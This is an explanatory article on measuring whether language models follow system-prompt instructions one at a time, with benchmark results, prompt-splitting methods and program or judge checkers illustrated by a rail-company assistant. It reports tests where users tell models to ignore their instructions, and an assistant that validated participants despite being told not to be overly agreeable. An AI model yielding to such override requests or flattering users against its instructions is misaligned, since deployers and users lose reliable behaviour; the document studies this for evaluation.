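# Checking a language model's compliance with its system prompt one instruction at a time

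## What a system prompt asks for and how compliance is counted

A system prompt is text that a company or developer places before a conversation with a language model to set how the model must behave throughout. Language models are the kind of program behind ChatGPT and many customer-service chatbots. A system prompt can give the assistant a name and a tone, fix the format of its answers, supply facts about the business and put some subjects off limits. The user, who then types a question, usually doesn't see this text. The user's message differs in every conversation and comes from someone the company or developer doesn't know.

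*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly settled convention that instructions in a system prompt hold for the whole conversation and override conflicting instructions in other messages. Models learn this precedence in training rather than having it programmed in directly, so they can fail to follow it by accident or because a user wants them to fail. Developers seem to have put unequal effort into teaching it. The published template for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, puts the system prompt before the conversation with no marker between them, which Mu and colleagues take as a sign that following the system prompt was not a major priority for the developer.

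Real system prompts contain several requirements. The same researchers collected prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish custom assistants, and from HuggingChat, a free chat service, and found an average of 5.1 "guardrails" in each. They counted only requirements with an objective pass or fail, such as answering in English, and excluded general ones such as being humorous. Including tone and manner would raise the average. One of their prompts, which has the model play Carlos, a duck in Baltimore's harbour, contains seven guardrails, including that Carlos must answer only in quacks and actions and must keep his backstory secret until the user types an exact phrase.

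Compliance is counted one instruction at a time. An instruction is a single requirement that a response can meet or break independently of the others. In papers, it is also called a constraint, criterion, rule or rubric item.

### An example: a rail company's assistant

Suppose a rail company runs a support assistant on its website, under a system prompt with eight instructions:

1. Reply in the customer's language.
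2. Use at most 120 words, unless the customer requests a full timetable.
3. Never promise a refund.
4. If the customer asks about refunds, list all five documents that a claim needs (ticket, booking confirmation, proof of payment, photo ID, bank details).
5. Look up the booking before stating a departure time.
6. Do not mention competitors.
7. Stay courteous.
8. End with one question.

A customer writes in English that her train to Leeds did not run yesterday, and asks whether she can have her money back. The assistant replies:

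> I'm sorry that your train did not run. You will have your money back within ten working days. To start the claim, please send us your ticket, your booking confirmation, proof of payment and a photo ID. Shall I send you the link to the claim form?

The reply is short, polite and in the right language. It mentions no competitor and ends with one question. But it breaks two instructions. The second sentence promises a refund, which instruction 3 forbids, and the list of documents leaves out the bank details, which instruction 4 requires. Instruction 5 does not apply because the reply states no departure time. A supervisor who skimmed the reply would probably catch the promise but could easily overlook the missing bank details.

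### Counting what a response gets right

A checker decides whether a response follows each instruction and returns a verdict of followed, broken or not applicable. A short program can check instruction 2, because it only has to count words. Checking courtesy requires reading the response for its tone, so the checker is usually a second language model, known as a judge.

Checkers make two kinds of error. A missed violation occurs when the checker passes an instruction that the response broke, which lets a bad reply reach the customer. For example, a judge might see a list of documents in the refund reply and approve instruction 4 without counting them. A false alarm occurs when the checker fails an instruction that the response followed, which holds up a good reply. For example, a judge might mistake "we will review your claim" for a promise.

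There are two ways to combine verdicts into a score. Instruction-level compliance is the share of all instructions that the model followed. The refund reply follows five of the seven instructions that apply, or 71%. Counting the inapplicable instruction as followed would make this six of eight, or 75%, so it helps to check which denominator a published figure uses. Full compliance is the share of responses that follow every instruction that applies. The refund reply counts as a failure on this measure because it misses two.

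Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, a benchmark of conversations with several instructions each, write the condition for full compliance as a product:

$$\text{pass}(x,r)=\prod_{j=1}^{k} v_j(x,r)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $r$ is the response, $k$ is the number of instructions, and $v_j$ is 1 if the response follows instruction $j$ and 0 if it does not. The product of the $v_j$ is 0 if the response breaks any instruction. Full compliance is the average of this product over many responses.

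The gap between the two measures widens quickly as a prompt gains instructions. If a model follows each of 20 instructions 97% of the time, and its misses are independent, it follows all 20 in about 54% of its responses ($0.97^{20}$). For the rail company's eight instructions, assuming that all of them apply, it follows all eight in 78%. To follow all 20 in 95% of its responses, the model would have to follow each one about 99.7% of the time.

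That calculation assumes that misses are independent, and the assumption matters a good deal. With the same 97% compliance on each instruction, full compliance on 20 instructions could be as high as 97%, if all the misses fell in the same responses, or as low as 40%, if no two fell in the same response. Xu and colleagues found that every model did better than independence predicts, by about 3 percentage points with two instructions and 6 with three. They attribute this to difficult tasks, on which a model tends to miss several instructions at once. Multiplying the individual rates therefore somewhat underestimates full compliance, at least for the short lists they tested.

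Full compliance also treats a missing closing question and a promised refund as the same failure. But a company that cares about every line of its prompt still has to look at full compliance, because many replies can break at least one instruction even when the instruction-level score is fairly high.

### How often models fall short

In the 2025 study, Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a real choose-your-own-adventure game and added between 1 and 20 if-then rules, each requiring specific text under a specific condition. They sent messages that triggered the rules and checked the output with simple functions. The five models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, handled a few rules reasonably well, but all their pass rates fell towards zero as the number of rules approached 20. The test included no hostile users, contradictory instructions or long conversations.

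Newer models still fail to follow dozens of rules at once. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports a test in which five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 checkable rules, such as a word range, a required first word and lists of words to include or avoid. By 80 rules, no model produced a fully compliant essay, however the prompt laid out the rules. The result combines trials that put the rules in the system prompt with trials that put them in the user's message. Few deployers use 80 mechanical rules, so this is more an outer limit than a typical case.

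*ComplexIF* comes closer to ordinary use. Its larger part holds 1,471 tasks with up to 20 instructions each, many of them matters of meaning such as persona, scope or audience. A program checks those it can and a judge handles the rest. To weed out impossible tasks, the researchers kept only those in which at least one of up to eight attempts by a strong model followed everything. Fourteen models then wrote the final response in each conversation. On average they followed 90.6% of the instructions, yet full compliance ranged only from 53.0% (Qwen3.5 4B) to 76.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). The figures for those two models show how the gap opens:

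| Instructions in the task | Number of tasks | Claude Opus 4.6: instructions followed | Claude Opus 4.6: full compliance | Qwen3.5 4B: instructions followed | Qwen3.5 4B: full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 215 | 92.2% | 84.2% | 82.8% | 68.5% |
| 4–6 | 526 | 95.6% | 82.3% | 88.1% | 59.6% |
| 7–9 | 470 | 95.6% | 78.3% | 89.0% | 51.6% |
| 10–14 | 236 | 92.4% | 55.5% | 85.3% | 30.8% |
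| 15–20 | 24 | 94.6% | 51.4% | 77.9% | 13.9% |

The stronger model follows each instruction about as often in long lists as in short ones. Its full compliance still falls as lists get longer, because each additional instruction is another one it can miss. The last row is less reliable than the others because it covers only 24 tasks.

Each task in a separate set of 1,245 has one to three strict rules of form, such as placing a keyword at an exact position, and programs check every rule. These tasks are much harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, complying fully on 48.4% of them, and the average was 25.1%. Conversation length made no detectable difference between four and ten user turns, although accuracy fell over 50 turns in the SEQUOR benchmark, which Xu and colleagues cite.

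These scores may not match how often deployed assistants fail. Only 529 of the 1,471 tasks in the larger set include a system prompt, none of the strict-form tasks does, and the published scores do not separate the system-prompt tasks from the rest. The scores also depend on the judge. Average full compliance ranged from 61.2% to 68.1% across three judges of the same responses. Claude Opus 4.6, the top model, also generated the tasks and the trial responses used to decide which tasks to keep, and it was one of the three judges. It still came first, by a smaller margin, when GPT-5.5 was the only judge.

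One of the 529 is an example of such a miss. The system prompt sets up "Pixel", a social media strategist whose knowledge of trends ends in early 2023 and who must acknowledge that limit when a user asks about later trends. In the fifth turn, the user asks which hashtags are popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the playful tone and supplied the hashtags and the emoji, but it presented its advice as current without acknowledging the limit.

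Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, put all their instructions in the system message. Their benchmark, MOSAIC, has 4,000 prompts for marketing emails, product reviews, FAQ entries and internal memos, each with 1 to 20 instructions from a pool of 21. The researchers tested seven models in November 2025, all of which have since had successors. Compliance varied widely from one instruction to the next. Nearly every response had short sentences and a clear purpose. Llama 3.3 70B followed an instruction to arrange the body in lists with dashes 99% of the time, compared with 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7% for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. No model avoided unsupported superlatives in more than 79% of its responses.

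MOSAIC's near-perfect scores slightly overstate compliance because its checkers give partial marks and count anything from 0.5 up as followed. A response passes the short-sentence rule, for instance, if half of its sentences are short enough. The benchmark's "prompt-level accuracy" is also an average share of instructions followed, so it is an instruction-level measure despite its name. Even with this lenient scoring, that share dropped for nearly all models once a prompt held more than 15 instructions, in contrast to the flat rates in *ComplexIF*. One possible reason is that a prompt with 16 or more of the 21 instructions is bound to include some that are hard to satisfy together. For example, required keywords tended to make the readability target harder to meet.

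Neither benchmark includes users who push back against the system prompt. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (Yeo and Kim, 2026) tests this in 16 models that read images as well as text. Each system message in its benchmark, VSysBench, carries one instruction, such as tagging every object with its location or answering only in Korean. The researchers asked each of 2,258 questions twice, once plainly and once with a line telling the model to ignore the instruction. GPT-5.4 followed the instruction 83.5% of the time when asked plainly and 83.3% when told to ignore it. Compliance fell from 79.4% to 75.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 52.5% to 30.4% for GPT-4o, and from 60.9% to 8.4% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Even a polite personal excuse cut the compliance of the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B from 55.1% to 25.5%.

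Even with a single instruction and a cooperative user, the best model failed to follow it about one time in six. Changing the judge moved the leading models' scores by a few points and swapped the top two, but the open models' scores still collapsed. The exact rates probably do not apply to a text-only assistant, because many of the instructions depend on what is in the picture. The effect of a contrary user is more worrying for the rail company, whose customers have good reason to press for a promised refund.

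*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compares the behaviour of a guided-reflection assistant, used in a randomized trial, with its system prompt. The assistant was instructed to ask gently challenging follow-up questions, but did so in 1.2% of its turns. It was also instructed not to be overly agreeable, but validated what participants wrote in 51.7% of its turns. When the prompt changed between two studies, the assistant's behaviour did change on rules that can be measured by counting, such as length, though each study had different participants.

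The 97% calculation assumes that the model keeps or breaks each instruction independently, so it doesn't hold for a model that breaks the same instruction nearly every time. If the rail assistant always kept seven of its eight instructions and always broke the other, its instruction-level compliance would be 87.5% and its full compliance zero. If it had an independent 87.5% chance of keeping each instruction, its full compliance would be about 34%.

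Asking a model to review its whole response does not reliably help. Mu and colleagues fed responses back to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and told it to edit them to follow the system prompt better. The pass rate rose from 47.3% to 51.5% on their own handwritten cases and fell from 54.9% to 50.5% on a set of rule-following games and security tasks.

The alternative is to check each instruction separately, in four steps. First, the deployer splits the system prompt into a list of single instructions, each with the conditions under which it applies. Once the assistant has drafted a response, checkers give a verdict on each instruction, often all at the same time. Software then combines the verdicts to decide whether to send the draft, block it or have it rewritten. For a rewrite, a model receives the draft and the instructions that the draft violated. In the refund reply, the model would need to delete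 the promise and add the bank details, while keeping the text courteous, under 120 words and with one question at the end.

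## Splitting a system prompt into separate instructions

The person or model splitting a system prompt has to decide where one instruction ends and the next begins. The rail company's prompt is already a numbered list of eight lines, but many prompts are running paragraphs, and even a numbered item can contain exceptions, conditions or more than one demand. The checkers then look only for what is on the resulting list.

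### What makes an instruction single

Researchers in several fields use much the same test for whether requirements are separate. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), which concerns written specifications for software, a model splits each specification until a program can violate each requirement without violating another. *DIALEVAL* (2026) adds that meeting one requirement must not automatically meet another. A 120-word limit and a 200-word limit would fail that condition, because any reply within 120 words is also within 200.

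Instruction 4 in the rail prompt shows that the test leaves some room for choice. An assistant can leave out the bank details and still list the ticket, so strictly the instruction contains five requirements, one per document. *Beyond Similarity* (2026), which describes a way of turning written guidance into rules that a model can look up, limits each rule to one subject, one context and one action. By that standard instruction 4 is a single rule, since listing the documents is one action. Counting each document separately raises the refund reply's instruction-level score from 71% to 82% (nine of eleven), though the reply still fails on full compliance.

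Published datasets are inconsistent about how finely they split instructions. For *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) collected real requests to AI assistants and split each into a list of constraints. When one user wanted interview questions that focus on critical thinking, problem-solving and knowledge of the field, the dataset listed these as three constraints. Another user wanted a motorcycle brand that conveys fashion, comfort, safety and five other qualities, and the dataset listed all eight as a single constraint.

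Instruction 2 ("at most 120 words, unless the customer requests a full timetable") contains one requirement and an exception, which belong in the same item because the exception limits when the requirement applies. Listing the exception separately creates an item that no reply can violate, since it only permits longer replies. Leaving it out causes a false alarm whenever a requested timetable runs over 120 words.

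Instruction 7, "Stay courteous", is already a single instruction, but it is vague. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) builds its test from pairs of opposing instructions and excludes constraints too vague to have a clear opposite. A company that cares about courtesy can't leave the instruction out. It could substitute a question that is easier to judge, such as "Does the reply avoid blaming the customer?", but a curt reply would pass. It could also require an apology in every reply, but that would add a new obligation, which *Beyond Similarity* tells its splitter not to do. Only the company can say what it meant, so a vague line is a good reason to ask.

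### From prompt to checklist

The splitter first extracts everything in the prompt that a reply could break and sets aside material that only informs, such as a ticket office's opening hours in the rail company's case. Ferraz and colleagues found that GPT-4 did this more reliably when they asked for three parts (the task, its context and the constraints) than when they asked for two. *Arbiter* (2026), a method for finding faults in the system prompts of AI agents, labels each block of a prompt as a mandate, a prohibition, guidance or information, and notes which topics or tools it governs. Keeping the original wording next to each instruction, as *SpecGuardBench* requires, lets a reviewer see whether the splitter added anything.

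Next, the splitter turns each instruction into a yes-or-no question. *DecIF* (Hui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a four-line poem about spring, which becomes two questions: whether the response is a four-line poem, and whether the poem is about spring. The first question could be split further, since a response could be a five-line poem or four lines of prose.

Hui and colleagues used such questions to filter training data. A model wrote responses, split the instructions into questions and judged its own responses, and the researchers kept only the responses that got a yes on every question. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 10,000 filtered examples, scored 75.8 on IFEval, a test of rule-following, compared with 72.1 without the filter. The gains on three other benchmarks were between 0.6 and 1.6 points. The filter seems to have helped, but the researchers did not compare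 it with a judge that assessed each response as a whole, so splitting the instructions may not explain the improvement.

A yes should mean the same thing for every question. In *DecIF*, a yes means that the response followed the instruction. In *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026), which splits safety regulations into questions about images, a yes means a violation. Either convention works, but mixing them in one list will cause some violations to be scored as passes. This mistake is most likely with prohibitions, because it is more natural to ask "Does the reply promise a refund?" than "Does the reply avoid promising a refund?"

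The splitter also records when each instruction applies and which one takes precedence if two collide. For the rail prompt, the result might look like this:

| | Question (yes means followed) | Applies when | Precedence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the reply in the customer's language? | Always | |
| 2 | Does the reply have at most 120 words? | The customer has not requested a full timetable | Gives way to 4 |
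| 3 | Is the reply free of any promise of a refund? | Always | |
| 4 | Does the reply list the ticket, booking confirmation, proof of payment, photo ID and bank details? | The customer asks about refunds | Overrides 2 |
| 5 | Did the assistant look up the booking before stating the time? | The reply states a departure time | |
| 6 | Is the reply free of any mention of competitors? | Always | |
| 7 | Is the reply courteous? | Always | |
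| 8 | Does the reply end with one question? | Always | |

The decision in the last column appears nowhere in the prompt. The company has to make it, because otherwise the model's behaviour may depend on the order of the lines. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models mutually exclusive instructions. When two conflicting lines appeared in the same message, the first prevailed 72% to 95% of the time. But when a policy came first in the system message and a conflicting line came later in the input, every Qwen model mostly followed the later line, while gpt-oss mostly followed the policy when it acted at all. If a company doesn't state which line takes precedence, it may therefore get different behaviour after changing models.

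The last step is to remove duplicates. An instruction that appears twice counts double in the instruction-level score and gives a judge two chances to raise a false alarm. A short program can find word-for-word repeats, but it usually takes a person or a model to find two lines that require the same thing in different words. *Arbiter* reports 21 patterns of interference in the system prompt of Claude Code, a coding agent. Interference here includes contradictions and unclear priorities as well as overlaps. *Arbiter* claims that a program could have caught 20 of the 21 by comparing what each block covers and whether it requires or forbids something. However, someone has to label the blocks first, and *Arbiter*'s own rule for overlapping scope relies on a language model.

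### Conditions, sequences and branches

A flat list suits instructions that all apply at once. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, describe how instructions combine in less simple cases. Apart from a single constraint on its own, their benchmark, ComplexBench, has three basic types:

- **And:** the response must meet several constraints together, such as summarising the news in bullet points and in under 100 words.
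- **Chain:** the response must complete tasks in order, such as giving the year of the *Mona Lisa*, then its background, then its impact.
- **Selection:** a condition decides which branch applies, such as describing a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese otherwise.

The types can nest, so one branch can contain a further choice. The researchers also sampled 300 everyday and 300 professional instructions from a chat service with over a million daily users. The everyday instructions were fairly simple, while the professional ones used selection and nesting more. A company's system prompt is probably more like the professional instructions.

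Several rail instructions fit these types. Instruction 4 is a selection whose other branch is empty, and instruction 5 is a chain, since the look-up has to come before the departure time. For a selection, the checker has to judge the condition before it can judge the reply. The customer in the example asked for her "money back", so a program searching for the word "refund" would mark instruction 4 as not applicable and fail to detect that the bank details are missing. The splitter should also record where to look for the condition, which is in the customer's message for instruction 4 and in the assistant's reply for instruction 5.

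When a response fails a step, ComplexBench also fails it on everything that depends on that step. A response that takes the wrong branch, for instance, gets no credit for meeting that branch's constraints. This rule raised the benchmark's agreement with people about which of two responses was better from 57.4% to 61.4%. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 met 88% of the requirements in "and" instructions and 68% in those that combined selection with chains, although the rule itself accounts for part of that gap.

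In the same study, Wen and colleagues found that using the split list to write responses can lower their quality. When they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the parts of each instruction one step at a time, its score fell from 68.2% to 65.2%. They suspect that errors accumulated across the steps. In separate checking, the assistant still receives the whole prompt, and only the checkers use the list.

### Splitting once or on every request

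A system prompt usually stays the same across conversations, so the company can split it into a list of instructions once, before deployment, and have a person review the list. The checkers then use the same list for every reply, so a mistake in it has to be corrected only once. When someone edits the prompt, the company must also update the list, or the checkers will enforce the old instructions.

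The alternative is to have a model split the prompt each time it judges a reply. *HIPO* (2026), a method for training models to follow system prompts, uses a judge that extracts up to three of the most important, clear and applicable requirements. The judge must also ignore any instruction that is ambiguous or conflicts with another. Seven instructions apply to the refund reply, so at least four would go unchecked, and "Stay courteous" might never be chosen. The selection could also change from one reply to the next. This may be good enough for a training signal, which averages over many responses, but a poor basis for deciding whether to send a particular reply.

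Splitting the prompt anew on every request has the advantage that the questions can fit the case. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026), a system for checking cases against legal rules, gets much of this benefit in two stages. It first breaks each rule into general conditions covering who must act, what they must do, by when and in which jurisdiction. It then rewrites those conditions as questions about the particular case, with a third possible answer when evidence is missing. The rail company could similarly keep a fixed list that a person has approved and add details from the conversation to each question. This would prevent a model from dropping an instruction from the list, though the model could still distort a question while rewriting it.

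### How splits go wrong

The best evidence on splitting errors comes from Ferraz and colleagues, who had GPT-4 split 302 user requests and then reviewed every split by hand. They corrected or rewrote 42.4% of the splits. The reviewers looked for constraints that GPT-4 had missed, made up or repeated, unrelated constraints that it had merged, and constraints that made no sense without the rest of the list. They were supposed to change a split only if a fault would affect how responses were judged, so the figure shouldn't include many stylistic edits.

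The 42.4% figure comes from a March 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models probably do better. The requests were also chat messages, often written hastily, whereas companies tend to draft system prompts with more care. But the requests averaged only 3.5 constraints each. If faults occurred independently in each constraint, 42.4% would imply a fault in roughly 15% of them, and about 72% of splits with eight instructions would need correction. This extrapolation is rough, but it suggests that longer prompts need more careful review.

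The same request can be split in different ways. In the study, one user asked for a blog post answering 11 questions about toasters. The researchers gave GPT-4 a worked example of good splitting that turns this request into eight constraints, but their dataset lists ten for it. The shorter list replaces the question of which toaster uses the least electricity with a general comparison of electricity use, so a post could satisfy that constraint without saying which toaster uses the least.

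Ferraz and colleagues tested a system that uses a small model, Mistral 7B, to split each request into separate instructions, then rewrites responses that fail a check. Replacing the model's splits with human-verified ones raised full compliance by 1.9 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and the judge, but using a better judge raised it more.

The damage depends on the kind of splitting error. If the splitter drops instruction 4, no checker covers the documents, so the missing bank details go unnoticed in every refund reply. The refund reply's score rises from five of seven to five of six. A rewriting model told to remove the promise might also cut the list of documents to save words, and no checker would flag the loss.

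If the splitter instead invents an instruction, such as "Apologise for the delay", the checkers will fail replies that the company is happy with, and the rewriting model will insert apologies that nobody requested. This fault is easier to notice because someone will eventually question the repeated apologies.

Wrongly merging instructions causes subtler problems. Suppose instructions 3 and 4 become "When the customer asks about refunds, list the five documents and do not promise a refund." A failed verdict no longer shows whether the rewriting model should delete a promise or add a document. The ban on promises also now applies only when the customer asks about refunds, a condition that was meant only for listing the documents. If a customer merely complained about a late train, the assistant could promise a refund and the checker would return "not applicable".

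These faults repeat in every conversation where they matter. Taking a majority verdict from several judges won't help, because they all receive the same faulty question, so the company has to check the list. In *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, a second model reviews each step of the split and deducts marks for missing or extra conditions, mishandled exceptions and pieces that need further splitting. Such a reviewer is cheap to run, but it may misread an ambiguous line the same way the first model did.

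*SpecGuardBench* suggests a more practical test, in which a model writes, for each requirement, a program that violates only that requirement. The rail company could similarly write, for each instruction, a reply that breaks only that instruction. If nobody can write such a reply for an instruction, it probably duplicates or conflicts with another. The company can also use the replies to test the checkers.

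### Instructions that pull against each other

Even when a system prompt is split perfectly, the resulting instructions can be hard to satisfy together. Instruction 2 limits replies to 120 words, while instruction 4 requires a list of five documents. Both fit in one reply, but the list leaves fewer words for an explanation or an apology. If the company added "End with the legal notice", it would directly contradict instruction 8, which requires a closing question.

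*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) calls two instructions a hard conflict if no response can follow both. In a soft conflict, following both is difficult but possible, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating a word. Companies can't count on the assistant to report either kind. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that models, particularly proprietary ones, were good at detecting conflicting constraints when asked, but usually didn't mention the conflict in their responses.

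The three IBM researchers devised a score for soft conflicts. They took 538 requests and gave each one ten instructions that a program can check, choosing word counts, keywords and other details so that no two contradicted each other. They then removed instructions at random to make shorter lists. For each pair of instructions on a list, a model answered the request under those two alone, and the researchers counted the responses that broke at least one. The score for a list of $k$ instructions is

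$$c_s=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\neq j}c_{ij}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the count for instructions $i$ and $j$. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The third row is a calculation from the published scores, and the last row shows how closely the score tracks the share of instructions followed after the model had rewritten its responses.

| Instructions on the list | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
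| Average conflict score | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.59 | 2.03 |
| Score divided by $k-1$ | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Correlation with compliance after rewriting | −0.79 | −0.63 | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.37 |

Elder and colleagues take the rise from 0.24 to 2.03 as a sign that conflicts partly explain why models follow a smaller share of instructions on longer lists, but most of that rise comes from the formula. It sums over $k(k-1)$ ordered pairs and divides by only $k$, so the score grows with $k-1$ even if the average per pair stays the same. The third row shows that this average did stay the same, as expected when the shorter lists are random selections from the longer ones. A list of ten has more pairs that could conflict than a list of two, but its pairs are no harder on average.

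A pair may also have a high count because one of its instructions is hard to follow by itself, not because the two conflict. The researchers did not test each instruction alone, so they could not rule this out. When given two instructions, Llama 3.3 70B followed 88% of them before any rewriting. If its misses were independent, it would break at least one instruction in about 23% of responses ($1-0.88^2$). That is close to the score of 0.24, if the score counts failures per response. The average pair may therefore involve almost no conflict, although some pairs surely do.

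The correlation of −0.79 for lists of two instructions largely compares a model's failures on a prompt with its success on the same prompt, because the only pair is the whole list. At ten instructions the correlation is −0.37, which accounts for about 14% of the variation in compliance. Elder and colleagues suggest that the link is weaker because some conflicts arise only among three or more instructions, such as limits on words, sentences and words per sentence, and because models may also struggle with the number of instructions. The score does respond to real contradictions to some extent. When the researchers stopped screening for contradictions, the average score for lists of ten rose by 18%.

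A company can make the score more informative by testing each instruction alone as well as in pairs. Suppose that, when given only one instruction, the rail assistant keeps to 120 words in 95% of its replies to refund questions and lists all five documents in 80%. If the two instructions don't conflict, it should follow both in about 76% of replies (0.95 × 0.80). If it follows both in 75%, the pair isn't the problem and the company should work on instruction 4. If it follows both in only 50%, the instructions conflict, and the company could exempt the list of documents from the word limit. Eight instructions make 28 pairs, so this takes some computing, but only when the prompt changes.

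## Checking a single instruction with a program or a model

Once the list of instructions is ready, the company has to choose a checker for each one. A program always gives the same verdict on the same reply and costs almost nothing to run, but it only works if someone can spell out the rule in full. A language model acting as a judge can apply a rule that depends on meaning, but it makes mistakes, sometimes about something as simple as the number of words in a paragraph.

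### Sorting the rail company's instructions

An instruction suits a program if the verdict depends on something that the program can count, match or look up. The requirement and its condition may need different checkers:

| Instruction | Checker for the requirement | Checker for the condition | What a program could get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer's language | Program that identifies languages | Always applies | Very short messages, or two languages in one message |
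| 2. At most 120 words | Program | Judge: has the customer requested a full timetable? | Very little |
| 3. No promise of a refund | Judge | Always applies | "You will have your money back" contains neither "promise" nor "refund" |
| 4. Five documents | Program | Judge: does the customer ask about refunds? | A reply that asks for "your passport" as photo ID |
| 5. Booking look-up | Program that reads the log of the assistant's actions | Program that searches the reply for clock times | "Just after two" is also a departure time |
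| 6. No competitors | Program with a list of names | Always applies | "The coach firm across the road" |
| 7. Courtesy | Judge | Always applies | Cold replies that contain "please" and "sorry" |
| 8. One closing question | Program | Always applies | A question without a question mark |

Six of the eight requirements suit a program, although two of those six need a judge to decide whether they apply. The refund reply breaks one instruction of each kind. For instruction 4, a short Python program can search the reply for each document:

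```python
DOCUMENTS = ["ticket", "booking confirmation", "proof of payment",
             "photo id", "bank details"]

def missing_documents(reply):
    text = reply.lower()
    return [d for d in DOCUMENTS if d not in text]
```

For the refund reply, the program returns "bank details". But it would also match "ticket" in "ticket office", and it would pass a reply that says "you need not send your bank details". The company can reduce such errors by requiring the assistant to list each document on its own line.

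For instruction 3, the judge could receive the customer's message and the draft reply with this prompt:

> Does the reply avoid promising a refund? A promise is any statement that the customer will get money back, whether or not it uses the word "refund". Explaining how to claim, or saying that the company will review a claim, is not a promise. Answer Yes if the reply contains no promise and No if it contains one.

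The judge's verdict depends mostly on the definition in the middle, which the company has to supply. The judge also needs the customer's message, because "Yes, of course" promises a refund only if the customer has just asked for one.

### How NSVIF chooses and writes the checks

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, automate this sorting. Their system, NSVIF, takes any prompt and any response to it, and works in five steps:

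1. **Extract the instructions.** A model lists the requirements in the prompt, with a one-sentence summary of each, and describes how they relate to one another. The researchers tell it to include only requirements that the prompt states explicitly.
2. **Classify each one.** A model labels each instruction as "logic", meaning that simple Python code can check it, or "semantic", meaning that it needs a judge. Ambiguous cases go to the judge.
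3. **Write the checker.** For a logic instruction, the model writes a self-contained Python program. For a semantic one, it writes a short yes-or-no prompt about that instruction alone.
4. **Run the checkers and repair failures.** If a program crashes, the model gets up to three attempts to fix it. After that, NSVIF gives up on the program and uses a judge for that instruction.
5. **Combine the verdicts.** A solver, which is software for working out whether a set of logical statements can all hold, turns the separate verdicts into one.

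If the response fails, NSVIF reports which instruction it broke and includes the program or the judge's reasoning behind the verdict. An assistant can use that report to revise its response. A company can also add its own Python functions, such as one that reads the rail assistant's action log.

NSVIF repeats all five steps for every response, including writing the programs. With GPT-4.1, this took about 159,000 input tokens (the word fragments that models process) per case, compared with about 1,000 for a single judge that read everything once. A company can avoid most of this repeated processing by having a model write the list of instructions and the programs once, and having an engineer review them.

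### How many violations it caught

Su and colleagues built a benchmark, VIFBench, to measure how well checkers work. It has 820 cases, each consisting of an English writing task with 2 to 10 instructions and a text that GPT-4.1 wrote for it. The text follows every instruction in 391 cases and breaks at least one in the other 429. The tasks use ten types of instruction. A program can check eight of these, including required keywords, titles and word counts, but topic and tone need a judge.

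The researchers score checkers mainly by F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of passed texts that really complied, and recall is the share of compliant texts that the checker passed:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The table compares five checkers, all using GPT-4.1. The percentages in the last two columns are calculations from the published error counts.

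| Checker | F1 | Missed violations (of 429) | False alarms (of 391) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge reads everything and gives a bare verdict | 69.1% | 347 (80.9%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| One judge reasons step by step under an optimised prompt | 67.1% | 41 (9.6%) | 173 (44.2%) |
| One judge argues the case as three experts | 78.9% | 117 (27.3%) | 60 (15.3%) |
| A model gives a verdict on each instruction and a solver combines them | 84.0% | 81 (18.9%) | 49 (12.5%) |
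| NSVIF, with programs | 94.8% | 23 (5.4%) | 18 (4.6%) |

Su and colleagues call a missed violation a "false positive", because they treat "compliant" as the positive result. Many safety papers use the same term for a false alarm, so readers comparing published rates have to check which meaning each paper uses.

F1 overstates how well the simplest judge performed. A checker that passed every text would score 64.6% on this benchmark, only 4.5 points less than that judge. The error counts are more informative. The simplest judge passed four out of five non-compliant texts, while NSVIF passed about one in nineteen.

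Much of the difference comes from counting. Su and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 tends to estimate word counts. In one of their examples, the task allowed 520 to 540 words, excluding headings. The step-by-step judge added up the words in each sentence and got 720, then recounted and got 653. It counted 17 words in the opening sentence the first time and 20 the second, though the sentence has 15. The judge rejected the text, but splitting it at the spaces, as a one-line program would, gives about 535 words, which is within the limit.

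### What the comparison leaves open

The rise from 69.1% to 84.0% may not come only from checking instructions separately, because several things changed at once. The simplest judge had to answer with a single word and no reasoning, while the 84.0% version wrote out every instruction, gave a verdict on each and passed the results to a solver. The experts' debate, which also starts by listing the instructions but uses no solver, scored 78.9%. Listing the instructions and reasoning about them may therefore account for a good part of the gain.

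The 84.0% version may check all the instructions jointly in one call. Its published prompt requests all the verdicts and the solver's program in a single response, and its token use, about 1,500 input tokens per case, is consistent with one call. If so, only full NSVIF uses separate calls, and it introduces the programs at the same time. The programs probably account for most of the further rise to 94.8%, given how poorly GPT-4.1 counts, but the study didn't test separate judges without programs, so it can't confirm this.

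The benchmark also favours programs. The researchers produced each non-compliant text by leaving one program-checkable instruction out of the task they gave GPT-4.1, then scored the result against the full list. The most common violations involved total word count, words per sentence, and starting and ending with the same word. The researchers didn't design any of the texts to break the instructions on topic or tone, so the benchmark barely tests whether a judge would miss such violations. For the rail company, the benchmark is decent evidence that a program will catch the missing bank details, but very little evidence that a judge will catch the promised refund.

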